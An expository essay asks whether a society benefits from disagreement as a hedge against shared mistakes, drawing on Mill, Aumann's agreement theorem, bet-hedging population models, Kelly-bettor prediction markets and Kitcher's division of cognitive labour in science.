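# Is full agreement desirable? Disagreement as a hedge against shared mistakes

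## The claim that a society needs some disagreement

A society is in full agreement on a question when all its members hold the same belief about it with the same confidence. Most people who argue about a question would like full agreement, at least if everyone comes to share their view. But some philosophers and social scientists have suspected that full agreement would put a society in danger. If everyone holds the same belief, everyone acts on it, and if the belief is wrong, everyone suffers the consequences. Since nobody acted differently, the society has no example of what it should have done instead.

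On this view, dissent (holding or voicing an opinion that the majority rejects) works as a hedge. A hedge gives up some expected gain to limit the loss if the favoured option turns out to be wrong. If the majority is usually right, dissenters are usually wrong, and a society that sustains them gives up whatever they would have achieved by joining the majority. Anyone who defends dissent as a hedge has to show that the protection is worth what the society steadily gives up.

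### Mill and the consensus society

The best-known precursor of the claim is John Stuart Mill's argument against censorship in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that nobody is ever justified in silencing an opinion, even if "all mankind minus one" reject it. The opinion may be true, in which case those who suppress it lose the chance to correct their error. More commonly, Mill thought, it is partly true and supplies something that the prevailing view leaves out. If it is false, hearing it still does some good, because people who never hear a true belief contested come to hold it as a prejudice and in time forget what it means.

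Mill's example of a partial truth is Rousseau's attack on civilisation. Mill thought educated opinion in the eighteenth century was nearer the truth than Rousseau was, but that Rousseau recognised the very truths it lacked, about simplicity of life and the effects of artificial society. So a dissenter can be useful even if they are unlikely to be right.

This claim rests on Mill's view that human judgment is unreliable on its own, but that people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience together. Experience isn't enough without discussion, because few facts are clear without interpretation. He also noticed that people rarely take precautions against their own fallibility, and that they rely most on opinions that everyone around them shares. Under full agreement, people have the most confidence in their opinions and nobody to prompt them to reconsider.

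Mill opposed silencing dissent, but he did not oppose agreement. He denied that part of mankind must persist in error so that the rest can appreciate the truth. He expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as mankind improves, and wrote that human well-being "may almost be measured" by the number and gravity of the truths that nobody contests any longer. He thought that losing live opponents was a real drawback, but a smaller one than the benefit, and he hoped that teachers would find a substitute for them. He considered the consolidation of opinion healthy when the opinions are true and dangerous when they are false, but a society can't tell from its agreement alone whether its opinions are true.

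A newer form of the claim comes from research on how people judge risks. The public often disagrees with experts and administrators about hazards, for example about where to put a repository for spent nuclear fuel or whether to allow genetically modified organisms in food. These conflicts cause political tension and may distort spending on safety. A consensus society would avoid the conflicts, but it would spend enormous sums on avoiding hazards if everyone believed they were grave. If everyone thought they were slight, it might neglect real dangers and harm the environment, as happened in the Soviet Union and other socialist countries that lacked a free press. On this argument, diversity of opinion is an asset because no party has access to the final truth about hazards, and a consensus society is undesirable and in any case unattainable.

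The argument overlooks the possibility that opinion settles in the right place, in which case neither harm arises. The Soviet example also seems to be about suppression. People who lived beside a polluted river may have known what was wrong with it but had no newspaper in which to say so, which supports Mill's conclusion about silencing better than any conclusion about honest agreement. The argument's one addition to Mill is that a shared mistake about a hazard can exaggerate or understate it, so a society that wants protection has a use for both its alarmists and its complacent members.

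### Why agreement looks like the end of good reasoning

When a question has a correct answer, two people who answer it differently can't both be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of a piano in your childhood home. You remember it in the living room, but your sister, who lived there too and whose memory is as good as yours, remembers it in the den. Each memory is evidence against the other, and it would be odd for either of you to ignore that evidence. If you both keep taking such evidence seriously, it is natural to think you will end up agreeing.

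The game theorist Robert Aumann turned this thought into a theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Suppose two people have the same *prior*, meaning the same probabilities before either receives any private information. They then learn different things, and each uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, to reach a revised probability, called a *posterior*. Their posteriors for an event are *common knowledge* if each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if the posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal.

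The proof starts with the set of all possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. The first person's information divides this set into pieces, and because her posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same number, q₁, on every piece. So q₁ is the probability of the event on the whole set. The second person's information divides the set differently, but by the same reasoning, q₂ is also the probability of the event on the whole set. Both probabilities come from the same prior on the same set, so q₁ = q₂.

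Aumann's illustration uses a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out treating every bias as equally likely, so after seeing h heads in n tosses, each should put the chance of heads on the next toss at (h + 1)/(n + 2). Each makes one private toss. One gets heads and moves to 2/3, and the other gets tails and moves to 1/3. They then tell each other their estimates. If each knows that the other tossed once, each can infer the other's result, and with one head in two tosses both arrive at 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other tossed, a single exchange may not be enough, because an estimate of 2/3 could also come from three heads in four tosses. Still, the theorem implies that they will keep revising and announcing their estimates until the estimates match.

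However, people can agree on a probability without having pooled their evidence. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives an example that can be restated as a raffle with four equally likely tickets. Ticket 1 has won. Ann has learned that the winner is 1 or 2, and Ben has learned that it is 1 or 3. Asked how likely it is that the winner is 1 or 4, both say 1/2. Each would have said 1/2 whatever they had learned, so neither finds out anything from the other's answer. If they had shared what they knew, they would have known that ticket 1 won and been certain that the winner was 1 or 4. So even ideal reasoners can agree fully and still not know something they could have worked out from their combined evidence.

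Real people mostly don't reach the agreement that Aumann's theorem predicts. *The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, uses an example to show how strange the theorem's conditions are. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him that she thinks 90%. If they satisfied Aumann's assumptions, she should expect his estimate to move, on average, all the way to 90%, whereas in practice she might expect him to move to 10 or 15% out of politeness. Aaronson had conjectured that honest people fail to agree because the necessary conversation would take absurdly long. He proved instead that two people need to exchange only on the order of 1/ε² bits to get within ε of each other with high probability, however much each of them knows. He concluded that attention should go back to the priors and where differences between them could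 come from.

Aumann himself had doubts about priors. The economist John Harsanyi held that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann pointed out that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily. This counts against Harsanyi's view, but not conclusively, since each may suspect the other of systematic bias in handling the evidence. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman identifies further assumptions in the proof. Besides sharing a prior and updating correctly on true information, the two people must commonly know which prior they share, that each of them updates by the rule, that each learns only truths, and that whoever knows something knows that she knows it. If any one of these assumptions is weakened, people with the same prior can openly disagree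 in some cases. Lederman has in mind scientists who have debated for decades, or jurors at the end of a long trial, whom it would be harsh to call irrational.

*Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that people give too little weight to other people's information. In the experiment, 500 participants in Chennai guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. The experimenters told them that every number from 4 to 16 was equally likely, which gave them close to a common prior. Each participant drew some balls, could talk to a partner who had drawn others from the same urn, and split the earnings with that partner. Participants' guesses responded 54% less to their partner's draws than to their own. Garbled conversation doesn't explain this shortfall, which was 87% when the experimenter reported the partner's draws directly. It was still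 41% in a second experiment, where participants sat beside their partners and watched them draw.

Among 4,489 people online in Britain and the United States, the gap was smaller, at 17%. Most of these participants (77%) said they had treated both sets of draws alike, but even they gave their partner's draws 15% less weight. The gap seems to arise partly because people produced their own draws themselves. When participants no longer clicked a button to make their own draws, it shrank to 4%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The size of the gap depends a good deal on the setting, but its direction is consistent. Different priors can hardly explain it, so at least one failure is in how people update their beliefs.

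Some disagreement exists because people undervalue what others have found out. If disagreement protects a society, then part of that protection comes from this mistake, and people who reasoned better might be less protected.

### Beliefs, values and actions

So far "agreement" has meant agreement about facts, which is the only kind Aumann's theorem covers. People can also agree or disagree in their values and actions, whether or not they share the same beliefs. Two neighbours may give the same probability that a nuclear repository will leak within a thousand years and still quarrel over building it, because one cares much more about people who will be alive then. Two councillors may both vote against the repository, although one thinks it is dangerous and the other only wants the site for housing.

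Actions are also harder to suspend than beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor whose colleagues all agree that surgery and medication are too close to call for one of her patients. She can suspend judgment about which is better, but she can't suspend treatment, because putting off the decision is in effect a decision against surgery for now. People who agree that a question is open could therefore reasonably act in different ways. When Mill recommends experiments in living in the next chapter of *On Liberty*, he is asking for variety in conduct.

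The kind of variety a society needs depends on the kind of risk it faces. Suppose a hundred people work in an office and all come by train. Each of them oversleeps, on average, one morning in twenty. This is an independent risk because it affects each person separately. Losses average out across a large group, so about five people are late on a typical morning. Now suppose the railway line also fails one morning in twenty. This adds the same average of five late arrivals a morning, but all hundred people are late on the same days, and nobody is there to open the office. The line failure is a shared risk, meaning that everyone who made the same choice is affected at once.

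Suppose 100 staff all take a train that fails one morning in twenty, so an average of 5 a morning are late because of transport. Sending half of them by bus would be a hedge. If the bus fails one morning in ten, the average rises to 7.5, but if the bus and the train break down for unrelated reasons, both fail on only one morning in two hundred. The arrangement does nothing to prevent lateness from oversleeping.

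Everyone in this office may agree that the train is the better bet, and the manager can still draw up a rota for who takes the bus. A stubborn minority who wrongly believed in the bus would protect the office just as well and save the manager the trouble, but the protection would come from their riding the bus. The claim that a society needs disagreement therefore depends on whether variety protects a society against its shared mistakes and, if so, whether it must be variety of belief. The computer engineer Wei Dai's case for a spread of confidence is relevant to the second question. Mill can be quoted on either side of it. He insisted that we hear opposing arguments from people "who actually believe them", and in the same discussion he wrote that where important truths have no opponents, we must imagine some.

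## How variety protects a population from a shared risk

Sending half the office by bus limited the damage from a train failure, but half was not necessarily the right share. The right share depends on how likely the favoured option is to fail and how much damage a failure does. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, calculated it for animals that choose where to nest. The same calculation applies to any choice whose results multiply from one period to the next.

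### Nests in the valley and on the plateau

The animals live for one generation each, and the weather in each generation is sunny with probability 0.75 and rainy with probability 0.25. Each animal nests either in the valley or on the plateau. In sunny weather, the valley offers shade and water, so each nest there yields three offspring, while all the young on the plateau die. In rainy weather, flooding kills all the young in the valley, while each plateau nest yields three. The risk is shared because all the animals in a generation have the same weather.

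The animals can't forecast the weather. Each picks the valley with some probability f, and its offspring inherit that probability. In a large group, a fraction f nests in the valley every generation, so the group multiplies by 3f if the sun shines and by 3(1 − f) if it rains. Over a typical run of four generations, three sunny and one rainy, a group with f = 0.9 multiplies by 2.7 three times and by 0.3 once, which makes it 5.9 times as large. With f = 0.5 it becomes 5.1 times as large, and with f = 0.75, 8.5 times. A group with f = 1 triples in each sunny generation but dies out in the rainy one.

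Over many generations, about three quarters are sunny. The long-run growth rate, which is the average of the logarithm of growth per generation, is therefore

0.75 ln(3f) + 0.25 ln(3(1 − f)).

The slope of this expression is 0.75/f − 0.25/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.75. The group that grows fastest in the long run therefore splits its nests in proportion to the chances of sun and rain, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. Converting back from logarithms gives growth of about 1.71-fold per generation for this group, compared with 1.5-fold at f = 0.5 and 1.56-fold at f = 0.9. At f = 1 the second term is the logarithm of zero, so the long-run growth rate is minus infinity.

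Expected growth gives a different ranking, though both calculations are correct. The expected factor for one generation is 0.75 × 3f + 0.25 × 3(1 − f), which rises steadily with f and reaches 2.25 when every animal nests in the valley. After 13 generations, the expected size of a unanimous group that began with ten members is about 379,000. This average combines a 2.4% chance of nearly 16 million animals with a 97.6% chance of none. Over more generations, the expected size keeps growing while the chance that any animals survive falls towards zero.

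Brennan and Lo simulated five groups of ten animals each. The unanimous group had an unusually long run of sunshine:

| Share in the valley (f) | Size in generation 13 | Generation 14 | Generation 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 87 | 42 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 462 | 768 | 61,131 |
| 0.75 | 31,149 | 69,954 | 173,996,290 |
| 0.90 | 435 | 1,155 | 7,203,495 |
| 1 | 15,943,230 | 0 | 0 |

In generation 13, the unanimous group was about 500 times as large as the group with the best split. It went extinct in the next generation, and its history contained no sign of the risk. The group with f = 0.2 was hedged, but it had most of its nests on the worse site, shrank by about 15% in an average generation, and also died out, in generation 22.

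Luck affected the comparison, because the groups evidently didn't have the same weather. In generation 7, for example, the group with f = 0.9 shrank by 70%, which happens only in rain, while the unanimous group tripled, which happens only in sun. The winning group shrank only once after generation 2, though about six rainy generations would have been normal. At its long-run growth rate, it would have reached about 6.6 million by generation 25 instead of 174 million. The final ranking matches the formula, but the formula is better evidence for that ranking than the comparison is.

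The number of offspring per successful nest doesn't affect the best split, but it determines whether the group survives. If a successful nest yielded 1.5 offspring instead of three, even the group with f = 0.75 would shrink by about 15% a generation, so hedging isn't enough to save a population when all its options are poor.

Too little variety also does more harm here than too much. A group with f = 0.6 grows 1.63-fold per generation, while a group with f = 0.9, equally far from the best split, grows 1.56-fold. A group that puts 99% of its nests in the valley and 1% on the plateau shrinks by about 6% a generation. This matters because real populations don't know the true probabilities. Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, note that estimating their chances from past data often leads people to bet too much. A society that overestimates its own reliability will likewise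 keep too few dissenters, and a token number may not be enough to protect it.

Biologists call this kind of spreading bet-hedging, and they first proposed it to explain why some seeds of annual plants don't germinate. Seeds that stay in the ground miss a good year but survive a bad one. *Non-genetic variability* (2020) gives the example of *Eriophyllum lanosum*, a wildflower of the southwestern United States that biologists believe uses bet-hedging. Bacteria that survive antibiotics by lying dormant may be another case. Tal and Tran warn that confirmed cases in the wild are hard to find. Variety in a population can come from identical genomes that produce different traits at random, or from a mixture of genetic types that suit different conditions, and an observer usually can't tell which.

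### When unanimity is safe

A wrong choice seldom costs everything. Let p, which is above one half, be the chance that the favoured option is right, and let r be the yield of the wrong choice divided by the yield of the right one. In the nest example, r was zero. If a fraction f takes the favoured option, the long-run growth rate, measured against a population that always chooses correctly, is

p ln(f + (1 − f)r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − f) + fr).

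To find out whether a unanimous population should split, start at f = 1 and move a few members to the other option. When the favoured option is right, each of them loses 1 − r, out of a total yield of 1 per head. When it is wrong, each gains 1 − r, but the total yield is then only r per head, so the same gain is larger in proportion. The move therefore raises long-run growth if (1 − p)/r is greater than p, which means that r must be below (1 − p)/p. Below that threshold, setting the slope to zero gives the best share for the favoured option:

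f = (p − (1 − p)r)/(1 − r).

With p = 0.75 the threshold is one third, so splitting helps only if a wrong choice destroys more than two thirds of the yield. If the favoured option is right with probability 0.6, a loss of more than a third is enough. At 0.9 the loss has to exceed 89%, and at 0.99 it has to exceed 99%. In this model, a society that is usually right about something, and loses half its harvest when it is wrong, does best if everyone makes the same choice. Variety helps only when the choice is close or a mistake would destroy nearly all of the yield.

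Just past the threshold, hedging adds little growth. Suppose p = 0.75 and wrong nests yield a fifth as much as right ones. With the best split, 87.5% of the group nests in the valley and the group grows 2.05-fold per generation, while the unanimous group grows 2.01-fold and never dies out. After 50 generations, the hedged group is only about three times as large.

*Transitions in optimal adaptive strategies for populations in fluctuating environments* (Mayer, Mora and colleagues, 2017) derives the same threshold in a separate analysis and identifies two situations in which it is misleading. The threshold assumes that conditions change at random from one generation to the next. If conditions persist for many generations, a mixture is always better in the long run, even when a wrong choice does little harm in each generation. A wrong choice that reduces the yield by a fifth in each generation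 reduces it by about two thirds over five generations. A mistake that people can't reverse quickly is therefore more dangerous than the loss in a single year suggests.

In the other situation, unanimity is better. Mayer and colleagues add a generalist type that does fairly well in all conditions, and for some probabilities it is best for the whole population to be of that type. In the nest example, suppose a nest on a hillside yields two offspring in any weather. If all the animals nested there, the population would double every generation, growing faster than under any split between valley and plateau. Moving a quarter of them to the valley would raise growth slightly, to 2.03-fold. A society that agrees on a sound compromise can be safer than one divided between two extremes.

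Unanimity is also best when the risk is independent. Suppose each nest has its own weather, sunny with probability 0.75. In a large group, about three quarters of the valley nests succeed in every generation, so a unanimous group grows 2.25-fold each time with almost no variation. Any animal that moves to the plateau lowers the total. In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) prove that for any pair of options under independent risk, the one with the higher expected yield is best for both the individual and the population. Even a small group of ten nests is fairly safe, because the chance that they all fail together is about one in a million, compared with one in four under shared weather.

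Hedging makes up only part of the difference in growth between shared and independent risk. With the best split, the population under shared weather grows 1.71-fold, compared with 2.25-fold under independent risk. In an example by Brennan and Lo with p = 0.6, the population under independent risk grows 17.6% faster per generation and is about 3,325 times as large after 50 generations. A society that can turn a shared risk into many independent ones gains more than it would by hedging.

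Most risks are partly shared and partly independent. Brennan and Lo show that the independent part then acts like a fixed addition to the average yield. Suppose every nest produces two more offspring on average, regardless of the weather. Right and wrong nests then yield five and two, so r is 0.4, which is above one third, and the animals should all nest in the valley again. People with savings or other income likewise have less need for variety in any one decision.

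If evolution under shared risks shaped human habits, people might split their guesses even where splitting gains them nothing, and do so more often when wrong guesses pay nothing. To test this, Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, asked 82 volunteers to guess, 200 times each, which of two film stars would appear on a screen. One star appeared 70% of the time, but the participants weren't told the odds. A correct guess paid two virtual dollars. A wrong guess paid nothing for some participants (r = 0) and one virtual dollar for the others (r = 0.5). With p = 0.7, the threshold for r is about 0.43, so the model predicts that the first group will split their guesses 70/30 and the second will always guess the more common star. Always guessing that star earns the most money on average in both groups.

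Among the 75 participants whose data the experimenters kept, those in the first condition split their guesses more (p = 0.022 in a one-sided test), but not in the exact proportions the model predicts. The difference also appeared only among participants who reported having a strategy, and 44% of participants believed they had found a pattern in the random sequence. These results could also have an ordinary explanation, since people have less reason to look for a pattern when a wrong guess still pays. Each participant played alone, so the experiment tested whether people habitually spread their choices, not whether groups do so when they face a danger together.

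### A market of people who never change their minds

The nesting animals differ in their choices but have no beliefs, so betting is a better model of differing beliefs. In 1956 John Kelly asked how a gambler should divide his money over a long series of races. A gambler who maximises expected wealth stakes everything on one horse and is eventually ruined, so Kelly proposed maximising the long-run growth rate of wealth. As Tal and Tran explain, a gambler who follows this rule and has to stake all his money on every race should divide it in proportion to the horses' chances, whatever odds the bookmaker offers. The best split of the nests follows the same rule, with offspring in place of money.

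*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a market in which everyone bets by Kelly's rule. The market trades a contract that pays $1 if some event happens, so its price can serve as a forecast. A price of $0.65, for example, corresponds to a forecast of 65%. A bettor bets on the event if her own probability is higher than the price and against it if her probability is lower. She stakes more the further her probability is from the price. Bettors in this model don't revise their beliefs when they see the price. Bets on each side balance when the price equals the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

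Two bettors have $50 each. The first gives an event a probability of 0.9, the second gives it 0.4, and the price is 0.65. Under Kelly's rule, the first bettor stakes (0.9 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) of her money, about $36, on the event, and the second stakes (0.65 − 0.4)/0.65 of his, about $19, against it. If the event happens, she wins his stake, and they have about $69 and $31. When they bet on the next event of the same kind, her belief has more weight, and the price rises to 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.4, or about 0.75. If the first event doesn't happen, she loses her $36 to him, and the price falls to about 0.47.

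Neither bettor has changed their mind, but the price has moved towards the better forecaster's estimate. It has moved exactly as far as the estimate of someone who began by thinking each bettor equally likely to be right. By Bayes' rule, that person would now give the first bettor a probability of 0.5 × 0.9/0.65, or 0.69, of being right, which equals her share of the money. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that wealth moves this way for any number of Kelly bettors. If both bettors had started at 0.9, the price would have been 0.9, neither would have bet, and no run of failures could have changed the price.

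In their simulation, 100 traders with equal wealth and randomly chosen beliefs bet 150 times on an event whose true probability was 0.5. The traders never changed their beliefs, but the price still closely followed the observed frequency of the event. After 15 rounds, in which the event had happened ten times, the richest traders were those who believed the probability was near two thirds. The price in such a market is close to (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h successes in n rounds, so traders who learn nothing from the results or from one another produce the same estimate that Aumann's reasoners made for a coin of unknown bias.

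Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly the market can do. They score forecasts by log loss, so a forecaster who gave probability q to what then happened loses ln(1/q) for that round. Over any number of rounds, the market's total loss exceeds that of any given trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is the trader's initial share of all wealth. This is because a trader who forecasts better than the market gains wealth in exact proportion to her advantage, and she can never own more than all of it. With 100 equal traders, the market's total loss can exceed the best trader's by at most ln(100), or about 4.6, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. This is the same as the loss from a single forecast that gave a 1% chance to something that then happened.

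Because of the logarithm, keeping an unpopular view available raises the limit only a little. If the best forecaster starts with one millionth of the wealth, the limit rises only to 13.8, though there is no limit if she starts with none. A market can therefore recover from a badly wrong consensus, provided that someone with a little money disagreed.

This guarantee is relative to the market's best trader, who may be wrong. Suppose the true probability in the two-bettor example is 0.6. The belief of 0.4 is the better of the two by log loss, so its holder eventually gets almost all the money. The price starts at 0.65, close to the truth, and ends near 0.4. The simulated market avoided this problem because its 100 beliefs covered the range from 0 to 1. Two entrenched camps provide much less protection than a range of opinions that includes one close to the truth.

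It also matters that the traders hold to their views. Many real gamblers stake only part of what Kelly's rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to moving one's belief part of the way towards the market price before betting. When traders in a second simulation moved 80% of the way, wealth stayed more evenly spread, and the price gave extra weight to recent events and kept fluctuating after the observed frequency had settled. This was a drawback because the true probability was fixed, but it might help if the probability changed over time.

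Still, an individual is usually wise to move towards the average. In an online sports forecasting contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues mention, the plain average of all predictions beat 99.7% of the participants. Almost every participant would have done better by adopting the average, but if they had all done so from the start, there would have been no independent predictions to average.

### From nests and markets to societies

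The population survives because the animals inherit the odds of nesting in the valley, not a fixed choice. If it consisted of valley families and plateau families who never switched, the first rain would kill the valley families and the first sunshine would kill the plateau families, so nobody would be left after both. In the mixed group, some offspring of plateau nesters resettle the valley after a flood. When a wrong choice is fatal, disagreement protects a group from repeated risks only if some of those who were right this time are willing to take the other option next time.

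People can improve on these animals by looking for evidence before they choose. If the animals had a forecast that was right 95% of the time, and 95% of them followed it, their population would grow 2.46-fold per generation instead of 1.71-fold. A better forecast therefore produces faster growth than the best split without one, and the population needs a smaller minority. Brennan and Lo treat this link between choices and outcomes as a simple form of intelligence, but add that it may take too many resources to be worth having in full.

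People can also revive an option that everyone has abandoned, for instance by reading about it. In the model, a lost type never returns because offspring copy their parents exactly. Brennan and Lo point to mutation and sexual reproduction as natural remedies. *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, a 2025 paper on self-replicating individuals, observes that when conditions change suddenly, at least one of several types can typically survive. That depends on the right type already being present. A society with books and archives depends less on living dissenters to keep old options available, though someone still has to think an old option is worth trying.

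Both models also remove those who choose badly, because their nests fail or their money goes to someone else, so later results reflect the choices that worked. In a society, people who turn out to be wrong often keep their jobs and their audiences. If influence doesn't depend on accuracy, a society may have as much variety as the simulated market and still learn nothing from it. But people also help each other after a disaster. If plateau nesters could share their food with flooded neighbours, a wrong choice would do less harm, and the survivors would include people with experience of both sites.

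The models also measure a population's success only by its long-run growth. Brennan and Lo cite the economist Paul Samuelson's objection to using this standard for investments. Maximising long-run growth is the right policy only for investors with logarithmic utility, who value each doubling of their wealth equally. Investors with a different attitude to risk, or with only a few periods to plan for, may reasonably prefer another split. Tal and Tran add that the growth-maximising strategy can involve very large losses along the way, which a small population may not survive.

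Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026), in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, measured this conflict in a simulated population of at most 100 individuals. One type multiplied quickly in good conditions and died quickly in harsh ones, and the other did both slowly. Growth was fastest when about 80% of newborns were of the fast type, but extinction was least likely when almost none were. When the proportion could evolve, it settled between these two values, and it was closer to the growth-maximising value in larger populations. If this carries over to societies, a small community should hedge more against harsh conditions than it would if it aimed only to maximise growth.

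In the nest model, the minority that nests on the plateau helps protect the population but has fewer offspring, an expected 0.75 per animal compared with 2.25 in the valley. Selection can preserve the split because groups without it die out. But an animal that could choose its site to have the most offspring would always nest in the valley, and if every animal chose this way, they would all be there when it rained. Scientists choosing which approach to work on can face a similar problem in dividing their effort, even when all of them reason well.

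## Why a community of good reasoners can all back one approach

In 1774, nearly all the chemists in Europe favoured the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804, Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines that until noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence supports phlogiston to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49, and that one of Lavoisier's experiments then reverses the two figures. If every chemist believes the better-supported theory, they all change sides as soon as they hear the result.

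None of these chemists has reasoned badly, but Kitcher calls their community badly run, even irrational. Someone who could assign chemists to theories, and who wanted the community to reach the truth in the end, wouldn't move every chemist just because the evidence had shifted by two percentage points. They would prefer some chemists to be a little slow to see which theory was ahead.

Kitcher thinks real science has benefited from stubborn people. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. The continents do move, so this example favors dissenters. Joseph Priestley is a fairer test because he was wrong, and he defended the phlogiston theory for longer than was reasonable. Kitcher still thinks it was "no bad thing" for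 chemistry that he persisted. Priestley could in principle have worked on the theory without believing it, but Kitcher thinks someone who only wants true beliefs would have little reason to do that.

### Two methods for one molecule

In Kitcher's second story, chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs to rule out possible structures, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building could have found the structure, so they are still looking. As a community, they failed to "hedge their bets" by having some chemists build models.

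Suppose a method would succeed with probability p if an unlimited number of people worked on it. With n people, its chance is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly adding people raises that chance. If k is 0.1, ten people give a method 63% of its full chance, and 30 people give it 95%. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the two methods can succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of their chances.

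At the best split, one more person would add the same amount to either method. If n of the N chemists use X-rays, this means that p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N − n)), and solving for n gives

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

With 100 chemists, k = 0.1, p₁ = 0.5 for X-rays and p₂ = 0.3 for model-building, the best split is about 53 chemists using X-rays and 47 building models. This gives them a 0.795 chance of finding the structure, compared with 0.50 if they all use X-rays. Moving just ten of them from X-rays to model-building would raise the chance from 0.50 to 0.69.

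The community loses little by hedging this way because so many chemists already use X-rays. The hundredth person to join the X-ray method adds about 0.0002 percentage points to the community's chance of success, while the first model-builder adds 2.9 points. In the nest example, by contrast, each animal on the plateau meant one fewer successful nest whenever the sun shone. A community of six chemists or fewer should still all use X-rays, because each of them adds substantially to the chance of success. The calculation also holds the number of chemists fixed, which Kitcher admits is unreasonable. If the surplus X-ray workers could have studied another important molecule instead, we would have to compare the value of that work with the value of model-building.

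A chemist who only wants to be using the method that works has reason to choose X-rays even after learning that 99 others use them, because joining them gives a 50% chance of being on the successful method and building models alone gives a 3% chance. Kitcher considers redefining a rational scientist as someone who does whatever is best for the community's chances of success, but he thinks this is an altruistic ideal, rather different from what philosophers have usually meant by rationality.

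### Chemists who want the prize

In a neighbouring country, Kitcher's chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it is equally likely to win. A chemist's chance of the prize is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. When all 100 use X-rays, each has a 0.5% chance. The first to leave for model-building has a 2.9% chance, so others follow until nobody would gain by switching. In many cases this happens when the number using the better method is close to

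n = p₁N/(p₁ + p₂).

In the example, 63 people end up using X-rays and 37 building models. Although nobody planned this split, their chance of success is 0.792, almost as high as with the best split.

The chemists competing for the prize have divided themselves between the two methods in proportion to each method's prospects, as the fastest-growing group of animals did with its nests. Unlike the animals, the chemists can reach this split through self-interest, because crowding lowers each chemist's chance of the prize and gives some of them a reason to switch methods.

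That reason disappears if the other method is weak enough. Suppose model-building has at most a 5% chance of working, however many people try it. A lone model-builder would have a 0.48% chance of the prize, slightly less than if they stayed with X-rays, so nobody switches. The community would still do best with about 38 people on model-building, which would raise its chance of success from 50% to 55%.

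Methods that need a critical mass cause a worse problem. In Kitcher's formula, such a method has a p(3x² − 2x³) chance of success, where x is the number of people working on it divided by the number it can usefully absorb. If each method can absorb 30 people and p₂ is again 0.3, any split that puts at least 30 on each gives the community its full 0.80 chance. The prize-seekers would stay at a split of 63 and 37 if they reached it. But if they all start on X-rays, a chemist who switches to model-building alone has only a 0.1% chance of the prize, a fifth of the chance from staying. In a community of 1,000 where each method can absorb 300, switching alone cuts a chemist's chance to a fiftieth. Large communities can therefore get stuck on one method even when everyone is selfish.

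Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory, where a director can switch methods and the graduate students have to follow. Enough people may then move together to make the new method worthwhile. In the community of 100, a laboratory of six is just large enough. Switching raises each member's chance of the prize from 0.50% to 0.52%, and other chemists then gain by following one at a time. In the community of 1,000, the first group would need about 58 people. So freedom to dissent may still produce little useful variety if dissenters can't bring anyone with them.

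### Rival theories and urgent decisions

A chemist can check whether a proposed structure is right, but it is harder to tell whether a theory is. Kitcher supposes that one of two rival theories is true, and that the evidence gives them probabilities q₁ and q₂, with q₁ slightly higher. If everyone works on the more probable theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false, so the expected gain is (q₁ − q₂)u₁.

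The community can instead give both theories enough workers. With probability p, the true theory then overcomes the problems it currently faces while the false one doesn't, which settles the dispute. This is worth u₂, which is less than u₁ because only some of the workers were developing the true theory all along. If neither theory overcomes its problems, the community gains nothing. Dividing the effort is better when

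pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁.

Suppose p is 0.5. When the evidence stands at 0.51 to 0.49, as it did for the chemists, dividing is better if settling the dispute later is worth more than 4% as much as being right from the start. At 0.6 to 0.4 that threshold rises to 40%, and at 0.75 to 0.25 dividing is never better.

The condition also fails when immediate action is very valuable. Suppose doctors in an epidemic have two theories about how the disease spreads, and most of the deaths will happen this month. They should all work from the likelier theory, because a correct guess now is worth much more than certainty next year. Kitcher assumes that a false theory never overcomes all its problems, an assumption he calls very optimistic. If defenders of a false theory can keep it looking plausible, dividing the effort settles fewer disputes than the formula suggests.

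### The priority rule

Kitcher's prize-seekers share their chances only with people who use the same method. Scientists also compete with people who use other methods, because of the priority norm that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1957. The first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and someone who makes it independently a month later gets little or none. This looks unfair to the second discoverer, who may have worked just as hard and as well.

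The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), defends the priority rule on the ground that a second discovery of the same thing brings society little extra benefit. Like Kitcher, he argues that the desire for credit spreads scientists across research programmes. But he allows that two programmes may both succeed, which changes the best split. Some people in the weaker programme will then only rediscover what the stronger one has found, so the community should put more people in the stronger one. The priority rule encourages this, because the weaker programme is less likely to come first.

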